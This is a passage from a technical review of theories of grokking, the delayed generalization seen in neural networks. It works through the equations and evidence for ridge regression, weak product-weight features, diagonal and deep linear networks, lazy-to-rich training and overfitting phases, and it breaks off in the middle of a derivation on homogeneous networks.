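Kim also tested the timescale on a nonlinear network with one hidden layer of 128 units that square their inputs. The network learned addition modulo 17 from 158 of the 289 pairs, starting from weights five times the standard size. With β = 0.9, η = 0.2 and λ = 0.0003, training accuracy reached 100% at about step 400 and test accuracy reached 90% at about step 10,500. The predicted timescale (1 − β)/(ηλ) is 1,667 steps, so generalization took a little over six times this timescale.

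Kim then varied η, λ and β over 27 combinations. Among the runs that reached 90% test accuracy in the available time, the number of steps they took to reach it was nearly proportional to (1 − β)/(ηλ), with an exponent of 1.01. All the runs used the same random initialization and training pairs, and excluding those that did not reach 90% may have affected the exponent.

The evidence for the mechanism is weaker than the evidence for the scaling. Late in training, the test loss approached its final level at a rate of 0.00045 per step, while Kim predicts 0.0006. But the linear theory gives 0.0006 only when the teacher has weight in unseen directions. When the training data identify the teacher, the rate doubles to 0.0012. A network that ends with 96–99% test accuracy seems closer to the second case, where the predicted rate is 2.7 times the measured one.

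Kim also directly measured the part of the weights that the training data did not constrain. At step 2,000, the data constrained 2,686 of the network's 6,528 weight directions. Along the remaining directions, the part of the weights that affected new inputs should have decayed together with the test loss, but it decayed several times more slowly. Kim attributes the slower decay to feature learning, because the unconstrained directions rotated as the network trained, which cannot happen in a linear model. Pracher and colleagues find the same 1/(ηλ) scaling in a multilayer network and a small transformer whose features keep changing after the models fit the training data.

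### Zero weight decay

In ridge regression, the delay is infinite at λ = 0, even with momentum. But the division run of Power and colleagues generalized without weight decay, and Levi's student models do too when γ is below 1. Kim states that the theory does not explain such cases. Their delay must come from some other slow process, such as the growth of features whose weights start out very small. Repeating a run with smaller and smaller λ can show whether weight decay causes the delay. If it does, the delay keeps growing as 1/λ; otherwise, it levels off at a finite value.

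## Weak features learned through products of weights

In the model of Gning and Dohmatob, the slow process is the growth of a single faint feature, not weight decay. Each label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The input contains a core feature, x₁ = εy with ε small, and d noise features z, which are independent standard Gaussian numbers unrelated to the label. The core feature determines the label exactly, however small ε is. The data are essentially those of Beck and colleagues, but this student trains on squared error, and its weight on the core feature is a product of two trainable numbers:

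f(x) = uvx₁ + z·w.

Gning and Dohmatob motivated their model with sparse parity, a task in which the label is the product of a few bits hidden among many irrelevant ones. A network has to discover which bits matter and then give their product enough weight. The model covers only the second step, because the student receives the core feature already computed.

### The equations for θ and w

With θ = εuv, the output is θy + z·w. A perfect student therefore has θ = 1 and w = 0, and accuracy on new inputs is Φ(θ/‖w‖), where Φ is again the cumulative normal distribution.

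The student trains on n examples by gradient flow on half the mean squared error plus (λ/2)(u² + v² + ‖w‖²). Let a be the average of yᵢzᵢ over the training set, which measures the chance correlations between noise and labels, and let B be the average of zᵢzᵢᵀ. Averaging yᵢ(yᵢ − f(xᵢ)) over the training set gives

h = 1 − θ − a·w,

the part of the labels that the student does not yet account for. Gradient flow then gives

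du/dt = εhv − λu, dv/dt = εhu − λv, dw/dt = (1 − θ)a − Bw − λw.

The larger v is, the faster u learns, and vice versa. If u and v start out equal, they remain equal, and the product rule gives

dθ/dt = 2εhθ − 2λθ.

The equation for w does not contain ε, so for small ε and λ the noise weights settle long before θ has moved much. They settle at (1 − θ)B⁻¹a, which is the least-squares fit of the noise features to whatever the core feature leaves unexplained. On average, d random features can account for a fraction d/n = γ of n random labels. This leaves h ≈ (1 − γ)(1 − θ), and therefore

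dθ/dt ≈ 2ε(1 − γ)θ(1 − θ) − 2λθ.

Without weight decay, this is the logistic equation, so θ grows exponentially while it is small and levels off as it approaches 1. It grows slowly because the feature is weak and the noise weights have already removed most of the error that would drive its growth.

### The plateau formula

After the noise weights have settled, their length is (1 − θ)G, where G = √(γ/(1 − γ)), so test accuracy depends only on θ. For a test target p, let k be the number with Φ(k) = p, which is 1.645 for 95%. The student reaches the target when θ reaches

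θₚ = kG/(1 + kG).

Define the base time ℓ = 1/(2ε(1 − γ)) and the effective weight decay β = λ/(ε(1 − γ)). Solving the logistic equation from a starting value θ₀ gives the time to the target:

T = (ℓ/(1 − β)) · ln[(1 − θ₀ − β)θₚ / (θ₀(1 − β − θₚ))].

If n = 400, d = 360, ε = 0.01 and there is no weight decay, then γ = 0.9, G = 3 and ℓ = 500, and θ has to reach 0.83. From θ₀ = 0.01, the formula gives T = 500 × ln 488, or about 3,100 time units. If the noise weights start with length 1, training accuracy reaches 95% after about 3 time units under the large-system equations. Test accuracy stays near 50% at first, then passes 55% at about time 1,800 and reaches 95% at about 3,100.

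The delay depends only logarithmically on the initial size of the feature. Reducing θ₀ by a factor of ten adds ℓ ln 10, or about 1,150 time units, and raising it to 0.1 shortens the delay to about 1,900. In simulations with these values of n, d and ε, Gning and Dohmatob plotted T/ℓ against ln(1/θ₀) and found the predicted straight line for both gradient flow and ordinary gradient descent. Making the feature fainter has a larger effect, because it lengthens the base time in proportion to 1/ε and, if u and v start at the same values, also reduces θ₀ = εu₀v₀.

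Two approximations are rough at this size. According to the Marchenko–Pastur formula, the slowest noise direction has a time constant of about 380, not much less than the base time of 500, so the "fast" and "slow" timescales overlap. The fraction of the labels that the noise leaves unexplained also varies between training sets, with a standard deviation of about 21% of its mean, and the base time varies with it. The predicted times still agreed well with the simulations.

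### How weight decay can prevent generalization

Weight decay lowers the final value of θ from 1 to 1 − β, or to zero if β is 1 or more. In the worked example:

| λ | β | Final θ | Time to 95% test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 3,100 |
| 0.0001 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 3,900 |
| 0.001 | 1 | 0 | never |

The target becomes unreachable once λ exceeds about 0.00017. Weight decay is so damaging here because a weak feature requires large weights. To get θ = 1 with ε = 0.01, u and v must both grow to 10. The minimum penalty for a given θ is λ|θ|/ε, so weight decay on u and v amounts to an L1 penalty on θ, multiplied by 1/ε.

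This also explains why weight decay cannot make the student generalize when there are more noise features than samples, although it does so in ridge regression. For γ > 1 the noise features can fit all the labels on their own. At γ = 1.5 the penalty for fitting them this way is about λ, compared with 100λ for using the core feature. With weight decay, θ shrinks to zero and test accuracy ends at chance. The strong-feature example in the previous section had the opposite outcome because the correct feature had the smaller penalty there.

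### Four outcomes for large systems

Gning and Dohmatob study the limit where n grows and ε shrinks, with a fixed target test accuracy above what the student can reach during the fast phase. They prove that if γ stays below 1 and weight decay is weak enough that β < 1 − θₚ, the noise weights settle in constant time and the student generalizes after a time that is a multiple of ℓ, which grows without limit. If γ still stays below 1 but β > 1 − θₚ, θ follows the same kind of curve but levels off too low for the student ever to reach the target.

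They also treat the edge of interpolation, where d approaches n as both grow. Here the noise weights take longer and longer to settle, though still less time than θ takes to grow. With weak weight decay, θ passes any fixed level below 1 on the time scale ℓ, but this no longer suffices. The settled noise weights have length (1 − θ)G, and G now grows without limit, so 1 − θ has to shrink in proportion to 1/G. It shrinks by a factor of e in each base time, which adds an extra delay of about

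½ℓ ln(1/(1 − γ)).

With stronger weight decay at the edge, θ still tends to 1, but the noise weights keep a fixed length b, the limit of βG. Accuracy levels off at Φ(1/b), so if b exceeds about 0.61, the student misses a 95% target even though it has learned the right feature almost perfectly.

For n = 400 and d = 395, one of the settings in the paper, the extra delay is about 2.2 times the base time, and the base time is eight times as long as at d = 360. But with only five more samples than noise features, the unexplained fraction of the labels has a standard deviation of 63% of its mean, so the edge formula gives little more than the order of magnitude for a single training set of this size.

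### How much the student memorizes

The early fit is only partial when γ is below 1. Noise features alone cannot reproduce all the labels, so training accuracy first levels off at

Φ((γ + θ₀/(1 − θ₀))/√(γ(1 − γ))).

For θ₀ = 0.01, this ceiling is 99.9% at γ = 0.9, 85% at γ = 0.5 and 64% at γ = 0.1. With a 95% training target and a small θ₀, early fitting requires γ above about 0.73. Below that, the student has to learn the core feature to meet the training target, so the run doesn't count as grokking by that standard.

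After the noise weights have settled, the mean squared training error is about (1 − γ)(1 − θ)², and the test error is (1 − θ)²/(1 − γ). In the worked example, training error stalls near 0.1 and falls below 0.01 only at about time 2,700, while test error falls below 0.01 at about 4,000. Test error therefore takes only about 1.5 times as long as training error to reach this threshold, whereas test accuracy in the same run took a thousand times as long as training accuracy to reach its target.

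The plateau itself doesn't depend on the choice of metric. Test error rises from about 2 to nearly 10 as the noise weights settle, stays high, and falls fastest at about time 1,950, when θ passes 1/3. The model thus produces an early rise and a late, accelerating drop in test loss without weight decay.

### What the product contributes

If a single weight c replaces the product uv, θ = εc obeys dθ/dt = ε²(1 − γ)(1 − θ) without weight decay. In the worked example, this linear student would need about 177,000 time units to reach the target, compared with 3,100 for the product. The faint feature is enough to cause a long delay, and the product shortens it because u and v grow faster as they get larger. With the product, θ accelerates until it reaches ½, whereas in the linear student it grows fastest at the start.

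The plateau also depends on u and v starting equal. If they differ, θ can grow even from zero, and the imbalance φ = ε(u² − v²)/2 sets its initial speed. Starting from θ = 0 and φ = 0.1, the student would reach the target at about time 2,200. Weight decay removes the imbalance at rate 2λ, which can add a third, even slower phase.

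## Diagonal linear networks

Gning and Dohmatob give only the core feature a product of weights. In a diagonal linear network, every input coordinate has one. Nishiyama and Imaizumi (2026), in *Precise Dynamics of Diagonal Linear Networks*, study the student w·x with

wᵢ = ½(uᵢ² − vᵢ²),

where all the uᵢ and vᵢ start at the same value α. The difference of squares lets the student start at w = 0 with internal weights of any size. The teacher is linear, and the interesting case is a sparse teacher, most of whose weights are zero.

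Training couples all the weights, because each weight's gradient depends on the errors that the other weights cause. Dynamical mean-field theory, a method from statistical physics, removes this coupling in the large-system limit. The combined influence of all the other weights on one weight then acts like random noise with memory. Every weight follows the same random equation, and the statistics of the noise must match those of the weights it produces. For both the weight errors and the training errors, the theory tracks how strongly the values at two times correlate and how much a small push at one time changes later values. When the two times are equal, the correlations give the test and training errors.

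The equation for a single weight is

dw/dt = −√(w² + α⁴ exp(−2λt)) · g(t) − λw,

where g is the effective gradient. The square root comes from the product structure. The data push u and v in opposite directions, so their product changes only through weight decay and equals α² exp(−λt). The learning speed of w is (u² + v²)/2, which equals the square root above. With unlimited data, g is simply w − w*, where w* is the teacher's weight.

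### Large and small starting weights

If α is large, the square root is initially close to α², whatever w is. The student then behaves like ordinary linear regression and fits its data in a time of order 1/α². With more dimensions than samples, it finds an interpolating solution that spreads the weight over many coordinates and generalizes poorly. Weight decay meanwhile shrinks α² exp(−λt), and this reaches 1 at about

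t = 2 ln(α)/λ.

From then on, each weight learns at a speed that depends on its own size. Large weights adjust quickly and small ones shrink to zero, which favours sparse solutions. The weights end at the solution of linear regression with an L1 penalty, which can recover a sparse teacher even when γ > 1. With α = 10 and λ = 0.01, the fit takes about 0.01 time units and the change comes at about 460.

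Nishiyama and Imaizumi identify this change with grokking. They call it sharp because, at fixed λ, its duration does not grow with α, while the wait grows as ln α. The product uv shrinks by a factor of e in a time of 1/λ, so for small λ the change itself should last on the order of 1/λ. At α = 10, the wait is only 4.6 times as long as that. Without weight decay, the change never happens, and a student with large starting weights keeps its poor solution.

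Small starting weights also cause a delay, but a different one. With α far below 1, a weight grows roughly as ½α² exp((|w*| − λ)t), and in the unlimited-data case it becomes comparable to w* at about

t = 2 ln(1/α)/(|w*| − λ).

For α = 0.01 and no weight decay, a weight with w* = 1 appears at about time 9 and one with w* = 0.5 at about 18. Weights whose targets are below λ never appear. The network learns the teacher one coordinate at a time, but this is not grokking, because the training loss plateaus along with the test loss. In the model of Gning and Dohmatob, θ grows slowly in the same way, but the noise weights do not pass through a product, so they can fit the labels while the core feature is still tiny. A slowly growing feature causes grokking only if some other part of the student can fit the training data first.

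The logarithm appears in both models for opposite reasons. The term ln(1/θ₀) is the time a small feature takes to grow, while ln α is the time large starting weights take to decay.

Without weight decay and with γ > 1, smaller starting weights lead to sparser solutions and lower test error on sparse teachers, but the training loss converges more slowly. On gene-expression data with 100 samples and 200 features, the final errors matched the theory closely. The convergence rates did not match closely, although they still fell as α decreased.

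The mean-field equations come from a non-rigorous calculation. Nishiyama and Imaizumi proved a version of them, over any fixed training time, for a slightly altered network that cuts off very large internal weights. The formulas for the two delays rest on further approximations, which they checked in simulations with 200 dimensions. When they divided time by ln α, the late changes in test error lined up across different large values of α.

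### Two training clocks in deep linear networks

*Deciphering Two Training Clocks in Grokking via Deep Linear Network Theory* (Tan, Gai and Zhang, 2026) studies a network whose layers can mix coordinates. The network multiplies the input x by L matrices in turn, so its output is Ax with A = W_L⋯W₁. It trains on cross-entropy, the extension of the logistic loss to several classes. The paper defines a classifier clock, the time until the training loss falls below ε, and a representation clock, the time until the simplicity of A is within η of its final value. In this subsection, ε is a loss target, not a feature strength.

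For the classifier clock, they assume that after some time the gap between the correct class's score and every other score grows at a constant rate ν. The loss then falls as exp(−νt), and the clock grows only as ln(1/ε)/ν.

The representation clock depends on weight decay. For a given A, the smallest possible sum of squared weights over all the layers is proportional to Σ sᵢ^(2/L), where the sᵢ are the singular values of A, its stretching factors along different directions. With two layers this is the sum of the singular values, and with more layers it favours a few large ones even more strongly. Let Δ be the difference between the current regularized loss and its final value. Tan and colleagues assume that close to the end the size of the gradient is proportional to Δ^κ, with κ between ½ and 1. Under gradient flow,

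dΔ/dt ∝ −Δ^(2κ), so Δ falls as t^(−1/(2κ − 1)).

With κ = ¾, for example, reducing Δ by a factor of 100 takes ten times as long. The gap between a time that grows logarithmically and one that grows polynomially becomes large as the targets become stricter, and Tan and colleagues offer this gap as the explanation of grokking.

This result follows mostly from its assumptions. At an ordinary quadratic minimum, κ would be ½ and Δ would fall exponentially, so assuming a larger κ amounts to assuming that Δ falls more slowly. The formula does not show how the delay depends on λ or on the amount of data. The two assumptions also cannot both hold indefinitely, because the gaps between scores can keep growing only if A grows without limit, and weight decay keeps A bounded. The logarithmic law can therefore apply only to loss targets that the network reaches before weight decay stops A from growing.

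The paper also applies gradient flow to A itself rather than to the separate layers. With more than two layers, this makes the force on a singular value grow as the value shrinks. When gradient flow is applied to the layers instead, weight decay shrinks an unneeded direction at a constant relative rate, as it does for uv in the models above.

To connect simplicity to good predictions, the paper relies on a bound that depends on the stable rank of the output map, which is the sum of its squared singular values divided by the largest squared singular value. The number of examples required grows exponentially with this rank. For a stable rank of 2 and a relative approximation error of 10%, the bound would be informative only with more than 10⁶⁰ examples.

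The argument extends to ReLU networks only under certain conditions. If the same hidden units stay active on each training example for some period, the network is an affine function of each example during that period. If the lower layers also stay fixed, training the last layer is ordinary logistic regression. The last layer may also learn first, because the gradient for the embeddings contains the weights of the layers above as extra factors. Those factors slow the embeddings' learning only if they are small, and large weights could speed it up. Tan and colleagues do not prove that the set of active units stabilizes, but the stable rank of their ReLU networks trained on addition modulo 113 fell late in training, which they treat as qualitative support.

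### Should linear layers come first?

Nam, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that researchers should exhaust models of this kind before they turn to nonlinear units. They call the common mechanism dynamical feedback, in which the size of one layer sets the learning speed of the next. For a target S and two equal small weights a and b, it gives

ab/S = 1/(1 + (S/(a₀b₀) − 1) exp(−2S⟨x²⟩t)),

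where ⟨x²⟩ is the average squared input. With S = 1/ε and ⟨x²⟩ = ε², the exponent is −2εt, the growth law of the core feature without the noise features. The noise features slow it by the factor 1 − γ.

Some evidence suggests that the curve also describes nonlinear networks. Nam and co-authors had earlier trained a two-layer ReLU network on many sparse parity tasks that occurred with different frequencies. A model with one product of weights per task, calibrated on the first task, matched the times at which the network learned the others. But the model contained the correct parity functions from the start. They also distinguish this sudden learning from grokking because it involves no gap between training and test accuracy.

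They adopt the lazy-to-rich account of grokking and conclude that a delay indicates a poor initialization. To fix it, they propose making the initial weights smaller relative to the target or rebalancing the layers. In 2024, Kunin and co-authors shortened the delay of a transformer on modular arithmetic by giving its later layers larger initial weights, so that the earlier layers learned more.

Whether a smaller initialization shortens the delay depends on which process is slow. It helps in the diagonal network with large α, where the delay comes from large weights that have to decay. In the model of Gning and Dohmatob, smaller initial values of u and v lengthen the delay, because a small feature has to grow.

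Nam and colleagues acknowledge that some phenomena may require nonlinear units, and modular addition is a clear example. If the inputs i and j are arbitrary symbols, a linear network of any depth scores each possible answer by adding a term that depends on i to a term that depends on j. The sum of the correct answers' scores over the whole addition table contains every possible term exactly once. So does the sum of the scores for answers that are one too high. The two sums are therefore equal, and the correct answer cannot score higher for every pair. This means the deep linear network of Tan and colleagues cannot solve the task they use to test their theory. Linear layers can explain how long a network takes to strengthen a feature, but on such tasks a nonlinear part has to create the feature first.

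## Two-layer networks that begin as kernel regression

The network that Kumar and colleagues study has to create its own feature. Each input x has d Gaussian coordinates with variance 1/d, and its label depends on a single hidden direction β:

y(x) = ½(β·x)².

The student has m hidden units with trainable weight vectors w₁, …, wₘ, and its output is

f(x) = (α/m) Σ φ(wᵢ·x), with φ(h) = h + (ε/2)h².

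The output weights stay at 1. The output scale α determines how lazy the network is, and ε sets the strength of the quadratic part of each unit. Training uses plain gradient descent on the squared error, without weight decay.

### Two summary statistics

Inserting φ into the output gives

f(x) = αw̄·x + (αε/2)xᵀMx, with w̄ = (1/m) Σ wᵢ and M = (1/m) Σ wᵢwᵢᵀ.

The whole function therefore depends only on the mean weight vector w̄ and the matrix M, which is the covariance matrix of the weight vectors when their mean is zero.

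The same two quantities determine the NTK. The gradient of f with respect to wᵢ is (α/m)(1 + εwᵢ·x)x. Taking inner products, adding over the hidden units and dropping the common factor α²/m gives

K(x, x′) = (x·x′)[1 + εw̄·(x + x′) + ε²xᵀMx′].

They also determine the course of training. Let r = y − f be the error on a training example, g the average of rx over the training set, and H the average of rxxᵀ. Under gradient flow on half the mean squared error, every weight vector obeys

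dwᵢ/dt = (ηα/m)(g + εHwᵢ).

The errors depend only on w̄ and M, so averaging over the units gives a closed set of equations for w̄ and M, whatever the width. Kumar and colleagues do not solve such equations, and they say that they have no sharp formula for the training time or the amount of data needed. What they calculate exactly is the test loss for any given w̄ and M:

(|β|² − αε Tr M)²/(4d²) + |αεM − ββᵀ|²/(2d²) + α²|w̄|²/d.

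The first term is zero when the weights have the right overall size. The second is zero only when M is the right multiple of ββᵀ, so all the weight vectors point along β or against it. The third measures the linear part of the output, which must be zero because the target is purely quadratic.

### What the initial kernel can learn

In a wide network with standard initial weights, w̄ starts at zero and M at the identity matrix, so the kernel is

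K(x, x′) = x·x′ + ε²(x·x′)².

Multiplying an eigenfunction by K(x, x′) and averaging over x gives the function at x′ times its eigenvalue. For the linear function x₁, the quadratic part of the kernel averages to zero and the linear part gives x′₁/d, so the eigenvalue is 1/d. For the quadratic function x₁x₂, the average is 2ε²x′₁x′₂/d², so the eigenvalue is 2ε²/d². The paper's main text has 2ε/d² instead, but the appendix derivation gives 2ε²/d², and the two agree only at ε = 1.

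One quadratic function, the squared input length |x|², has a much larger eigenvalue, about ε²/d. The target contains a small multiple of |x|², but nearly all inputs have almost the same length, so by learning this part the network learns little more than the average label.

According to earlier work on kernel regression, learning a function takes roughly as many samples as the reciprocal of its eigenvalue. That is d for linear functions and d²/(2ε²) for quadratic ones (d²/(2ε) using the eigenvalue as printed). For d = 100 and ε = 1, linear functions need about 100 samples and quadratic ones about 5,000.

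Counting coefficients explains the 5,000. Kernel regression with this kernel is linear regression on the 100 coordinates and their 5,050 different products, so it has to determine 5,150 coefficients. The rule therefore exaggerates the role of ε. Under the rule, ε = ½ requires 20,000 samples, but 5,150 are enough for any nonzero ε if the labels are noiseless and training time is unlimited. A smaller ε makes the kernel learn quadratic functions more slowly. With fewer than 5,150 samples, it also makes the kernel fit more of the labels with linear functions, which are useless here.

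A network that learns features needs to find only the 100 numbers in β. Earlier studies of two-layer networks that see each example once suggest that a number of samples proportional to d can suffice. For a quadratic target and one new example per step, theory gives a number of steps proportional to d ln d, which is about 460 for d = 100. With between a few hundred and about 5,000 samples, the network can therefore generalize if its features change, but not if it stays lazy.

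### Three conditions for a delay

Kumar and colleagues argue that grokking requires a poorly aligned initial kernel, an intermediate amount of data and a lazy start.

Alignment measures how much of the target lies along the kernel's eigenvectors with large eigenvalues. Kumar and colleagues compute it as yᵀK₀y/(‖K₀‖‖y‖²), where y is the vector of labels and K₀ is the initial kernel matrix. To vary alignment directly, they replaced the labels with eigenvectors of K₀. When the target was the eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue, training and test loss fell together. The network grokked on the 70th eigenvector, and it generalized on the 100th only when they supplied more data.

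The amount of data had a similar effect in the polynomial task. With 50 samples, the network fitted the labels mostly with linear functions and ended up worse than chance on new inputs. With 120 samples it grokked, and with 500 it generalized without much delay. With unlimited data, a delay is impossible because training and test loss are the same.

A lazy start matters because it lets the network fit the data before its features change. Near the lazy limit, the squared distance the weights travel is yᵀK⁻¹y. The full kernel K contains the factor α², so the distance itself is proportional to 1/α, and M barely changes when α is large.

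### Changing α and ε

In the sweeps, the delay grew continuously with α and disappeared when α was small. Smaller ε also lengthened the delay. As α grows without limit, the network becomes equivalent to regression with its initial kernel, and its final test loss is poor.

The equation for wᵢ suggests why. Kumar and colleagues divide the learning rate by α², so that the outputs initially change at the same speed for every α. The component of the weights along an eigenvector of H with eigenvalue h then grows in proportion to its current size, as in the models with products of weights, and its growth rate is proportional to εh/α. Doubling α or halving ε should therefore double the time the feature takes to grow, as long as the training errors are similar.

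But h is an average of training errors, so it shrinks as the network fits its data, and a perfect fit would stop the growth altogether. Without weight decay, the network can grok only if the early fit leaves some training error to drive the change in features. A very lazy network fits the data too well too soon and keeps its poor solution. (Later proofs treat networks in which weight decay forces the change after the fit.)

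A small ε also pushes the network out of the lazy regime, because it makes the kernel so weak on quadratic functions that fitting the labels requires large weight changes. Networks with worse initial features therefore sometimes ended with lower test loss than networks with better ones.

The three terms of the test loss provide evidence that features change during the delay. In a typical run, test loss first rose because the linear part grew. After about 1,000 to 2,000 epochs, M began to align with ββᵀ, the linear part shrank, and test loss fell. The linear classifier of Beck and colleagues produces a similar rise and fall with fixed features, so the shape of the loss curve alone would not have shown that features change. When Kumar and colleagues added a small amount of the correct solution to the initial weights, the early rise disappeared.

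### Grokking while the weights grow

Two earlier explanations rely on shrinking weights. *Omnigrok* attributes grokking to initial weights that are larger than those of generalizing solutions. Varma and co-authors proposed in 2023 that weight decay favours a generalizing circuit because that circuit achieves the same loss with smaller weights than a memorizing one.

Kumar and colleagues give two counterexamples, both without weight decay: the polynomial task, and a two-layer network with 100 hidden units that learns addition modulo 23 from 90% of the pairs. In both, the weight norm rises during training and the network still generalizes late. The delay in modular addition is modest, though. In one such run, training accuracy reached 100% at about 2,000 epochs and test accuracy rose at 3,000 to 4,000.

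In the polynomial task, the rise in the weight norm follows from the set-up. Kumar and colleagues subtract the network's initial output during training, because a large α would otherwise make that output enormous. A perfect student must then have M = M₀ + ββᵀ/(αε), where M₀ is the initial value of M. The average squared length of the weight vectors is Tr M, so it must increase by |β|²/(αε). The example still refutes the claim that grokking always requires a falling norm, but it provides little evidence about networks trained with strong weight decay.

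They propose instead that large initial weights matter because they make a network lazy. In a two-layer network, doubling the initial weights had about the same effect as multiplying α by four on the final test loss and on how far the weights moved relative to their initial size. Rescaling the labels can also make a network lazy.

### MNIST, a transformer and a student-teacher task

If laziness is the cause, changing α should change the delay in other networks too. *Omnigrok* had produced grokking on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, by enlarging the initial weights. Kumar and colleagues removed the delay by reducing α to 0.0001 without changing the initial weights.

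They also varied α in a one-layer transformer trained on modular addition with cross-entropy loss and AdamW, a version of Adam with decoupled weight decay. At α = 0.15 the delay almost disappeared, and larger values lengthened it. Stronger weight decay shortened it. At α = 0.5, raising weight decay from 1 to 5 removed a long delay, and raising α to 1.4 brought the delay back.

The transformer experiment is weaker evidence for the mechanism than these results suggest. It shows that α affects the delay, but not that the transformer begins as kernel regression, because the transformer's loss departed from that of the linearized network early in training. The transformer still grokked. Kumar and colleagues conclude that the change from lazy to rich training is sufficient for delayed generalization but not necessary. They also say they do not understand well how adaptive optimizers such as Adam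 contribute to the delay.

The student-teacher task provides even weaker evidence. A network with two hidden layers of 100 tanh units is trained to imitate another of the same shape, and its answer counts as correct if it is within 0.001 of the teacher's. Changing α lengthened or removed the delay in accuracy, but training and test loss followed each other throughout. In an appendix, Kumar and colleagues call the apparent grokking a mirage produced by the threshold. The same accuracy artefact appears in linear regression. They track loss partly because of this artefact and partly because gradient descent acts on loss rather than accuracy.

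### Delay without a change in features

Amir derives what happens when the kernel never changes. An error component with eigenvalue κ then shrinks as exp(−κt), and by time t it has changed the prediction on a new input by

k(1 − exp(−κt))/κ

times its initial size, where k measures the kernel's link between that input and the component. If κ is small, the factor (1 − exp(−κt))/κ keeps growing until t is well past 1/κ, and it ends at the large value 1/κ. A component that makes up very little of the training labels can therefore have a large effect on new predictions, and have it late.

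Amir's simplest example works like the earlier two-direction model, with one fast component and one slow one. The slow component is so small in the training labels that the network can meet the training target without learning it, but the test error depends entirely on it. The delay is again inversely proportional to the slow rate.

So a long delay doesn't show that a network has left the lazy regime. The final test loss is better evidence, because a network with a fixed kernel can only reach the kernel regression solution for its data, however long it trains. In the polynomial task with a few hundred samples, that solution has a high test loss, so a network that reaches a low test loss must have learned new features.

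### Clustered XOR data

*Benign Overfitting and Grokking in ReLU Networks for XOR Cluster Data* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) proves that a two-layer network first overfits and later generalizes on another nonlinear task. The positive examples form two Gaussian clusters centred at μ₁ and −μ₁, and the negative examples form two centred at μ₂ and −μ₂, where μ₁ and μ₂ are perpendicular and equally long. A small fraction of the training labels is wrong. The network has ReLU activations and fixed output weights, and gradient descent on the logistic loss trains only its hidden layer.

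The initial weights are so small that the first step replaces them almost entirely. If the network is wide, its prediction after that step is approximately the sign of

x · Σ yᵢxᵢ,

which is a linear classifier. The number of dimensions is so large that the training inputs are almost perpendicular to each other. For a training input, its own term in the sum therefore outweighs all the others, and the classifier reproduces every label, including the wrong ones. On new inputs it is no better than chance, because a linear function has opposite signs at μ₁ and −μ₁ and so gets one of the two clusters wrong.

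In later steps, units with positive output weights align with μ₁ or −μ₁, and units with negative ones align with μ₂ or −μ₂. For a suitable group of positive units, the average weight along μ₁ grows in proportion to the number of steps. For nearly all the negative units, the weight along μ₁ grows at only about √(ln n/n) times that rate, where n is the number of training examples. The positive units therefore come to dominate the output near μ₁. Similarly, they dominate near −μ₁, and the negative units dominate near μ₂ and −μ₂. The theorem guarantees a tiny test error from step Cn^0.01 to step √n, where C is a large constant. The network still fits every training label during this time.

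The theorem guarantees chance-level test error only at step 1, so generalization could begin at step 2. The factor n^0.01 does not establish a longer delay, because it is only 1.15 for a million samples and appears in an upper bound on the time to generalize. Proving a delay requires a lower bound. In the simulations, the units had clearly aligned with the cluster centres by step 15.

The assumptions on the dimension and the distance between clusters are also extreme. Together they require more than n⁵ dimensions for n samples, or over ten billion for 100 samples. Like the network of Kumar and colleagues, this one first fits the data with a nearly linear function that fails on new inputs. But it does not reach that function through lazy training in their sense, because its first step changes the weights by far more than their initial size.

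### When overfitting comes last

Feature learning can also be the faster process. Montanari and Urbani (2025), in *Dynamical Decoupling of Generalization and Overfitting in Large Two-Layer Networks*, study a student that first learns the feature, then overfits and loses it again. Its output is

f(x) = (1/m) Σ aᵢσ(wᵢ·x),

where σ is a nonlinear function, the hidden weight vectors wᵢ keep length 1 and the output weights aᵢ are trainable. The labels are a function of one hidden direction plus noise. The number of samples is proportional to md, the number of hidden weights, and there is no weight decay.

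To fit the noise, the output weights must reach a size of order √m. If they start at a size that does not depend on m, they take a time of order m to get there. The feature takes a time that does not depend on m. A wide network therefore learns the feature long before it can memorize the noise. If the output weights start at order √m, the sequence is different:

| Initial output weights | Time | Training error | Test error |
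|---|---|---|---|
| Order 1 | Order 1 | falls | falls with it |
| Order 1 | Between 1 and m | falls slowly | roughly constant |
| Order 1 | Order m or later | falls to zero | rises |
| Order √m | Order 1/m | falls | falls with it |
| Order √m | Order 1 | falls | constant |
| Order √m | Order m | falls to zero | rises |

With small output weights, the test error can fall to the level of the label noise in the first phase. In the last phase, the hidden weights turn away from the hidden direction until their component along it is only of order 1/√m. Montanari and Urbani call this feature unlearning. The best time to stop training is the end of the first phase. At a fixed ratio of samples to weights, wider networks start to overfit later.

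With large output weights, the network first learns the best linear approximation to the target, much as the initial kernel would. During the second phase, the hidden weights change by an amount comparable to their own length, but only perpendicular to the hidden direction, so the training error falls and the test error doesn't. If the output weights start above a certain multiple of √m, the training error reaches zero in this phase and the third phase never occurs. The network doesn't generalize late in either case. This agrees with the poor final test loss that Kumar and colleagues found at very large α. It also shows that feature learning requires the hidden weights to change in the right direction, not just by a large amount.

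These results come from dynamical mean-field theory, which Nishiyama and Imaizumi also used for diagonal networks. Here the equations are exact only for a modified problem that replaces the error on each training example with a Gaussian random function of the weights that has the same mean and covariance. In simulations with 200 input dimensions, ordinary two-layer networks followed the predicted curves well.

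Montanari and Urbani also prove a weaker result without this approximation. For small initial output weights, the gap between training and test error is at most of order (1 + t)²/√m, so it stays small while t is much less than m^(1/4). A network 16 times as wide is therefore guaranteed to avoid serious overfitting for about twice as long, whereas the mean-field equations predict about 16 times as long.

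## Nonlinear networks with large initial weights and small weight decay

Without weight decay, a very lazy network keeps its early, poor solution. Weight decay continues to act after the fit. Lyu, Jin and colleagues (2023), in *Dichotomy of Early and Late Phase Implicit Biases Can Provably Induce Grokking*, prove that it eventually drives a broad class of networks out of the lazy regime. If the initial weights have scale α, this happens at about time

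(1/λ) ln α.

### Where the logarithm comes from

The theorem covers homogeneous networks, in which multiplying every weight by c multiplies the output by a fixed power of c:

f(cθ; x) = c^L f(θ; x).

A ReLU network without biases has this property, with L equal to its number of layers, but the proof also requires the output to be smooth in the weights, which excludes ReLU. Training follows gradient flow from αθ̄, where θ̄ is a fixed weight vector for which the network outputs zero on every input.

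Suppose that the weights mostly just shrink. Their scale at time t is then s = α exp(−λt), and we can write θ = s(θ̄ + δ), where δ is the relative change that the data have caused. Homogeneity takes s out of the network, and since f(θ̄; x) = 0, a first-order expansion gives

f(θ; x) = s^L f(θ̄ + δ; x) ≈ s^L ∇f(θ̄; x) · δ.

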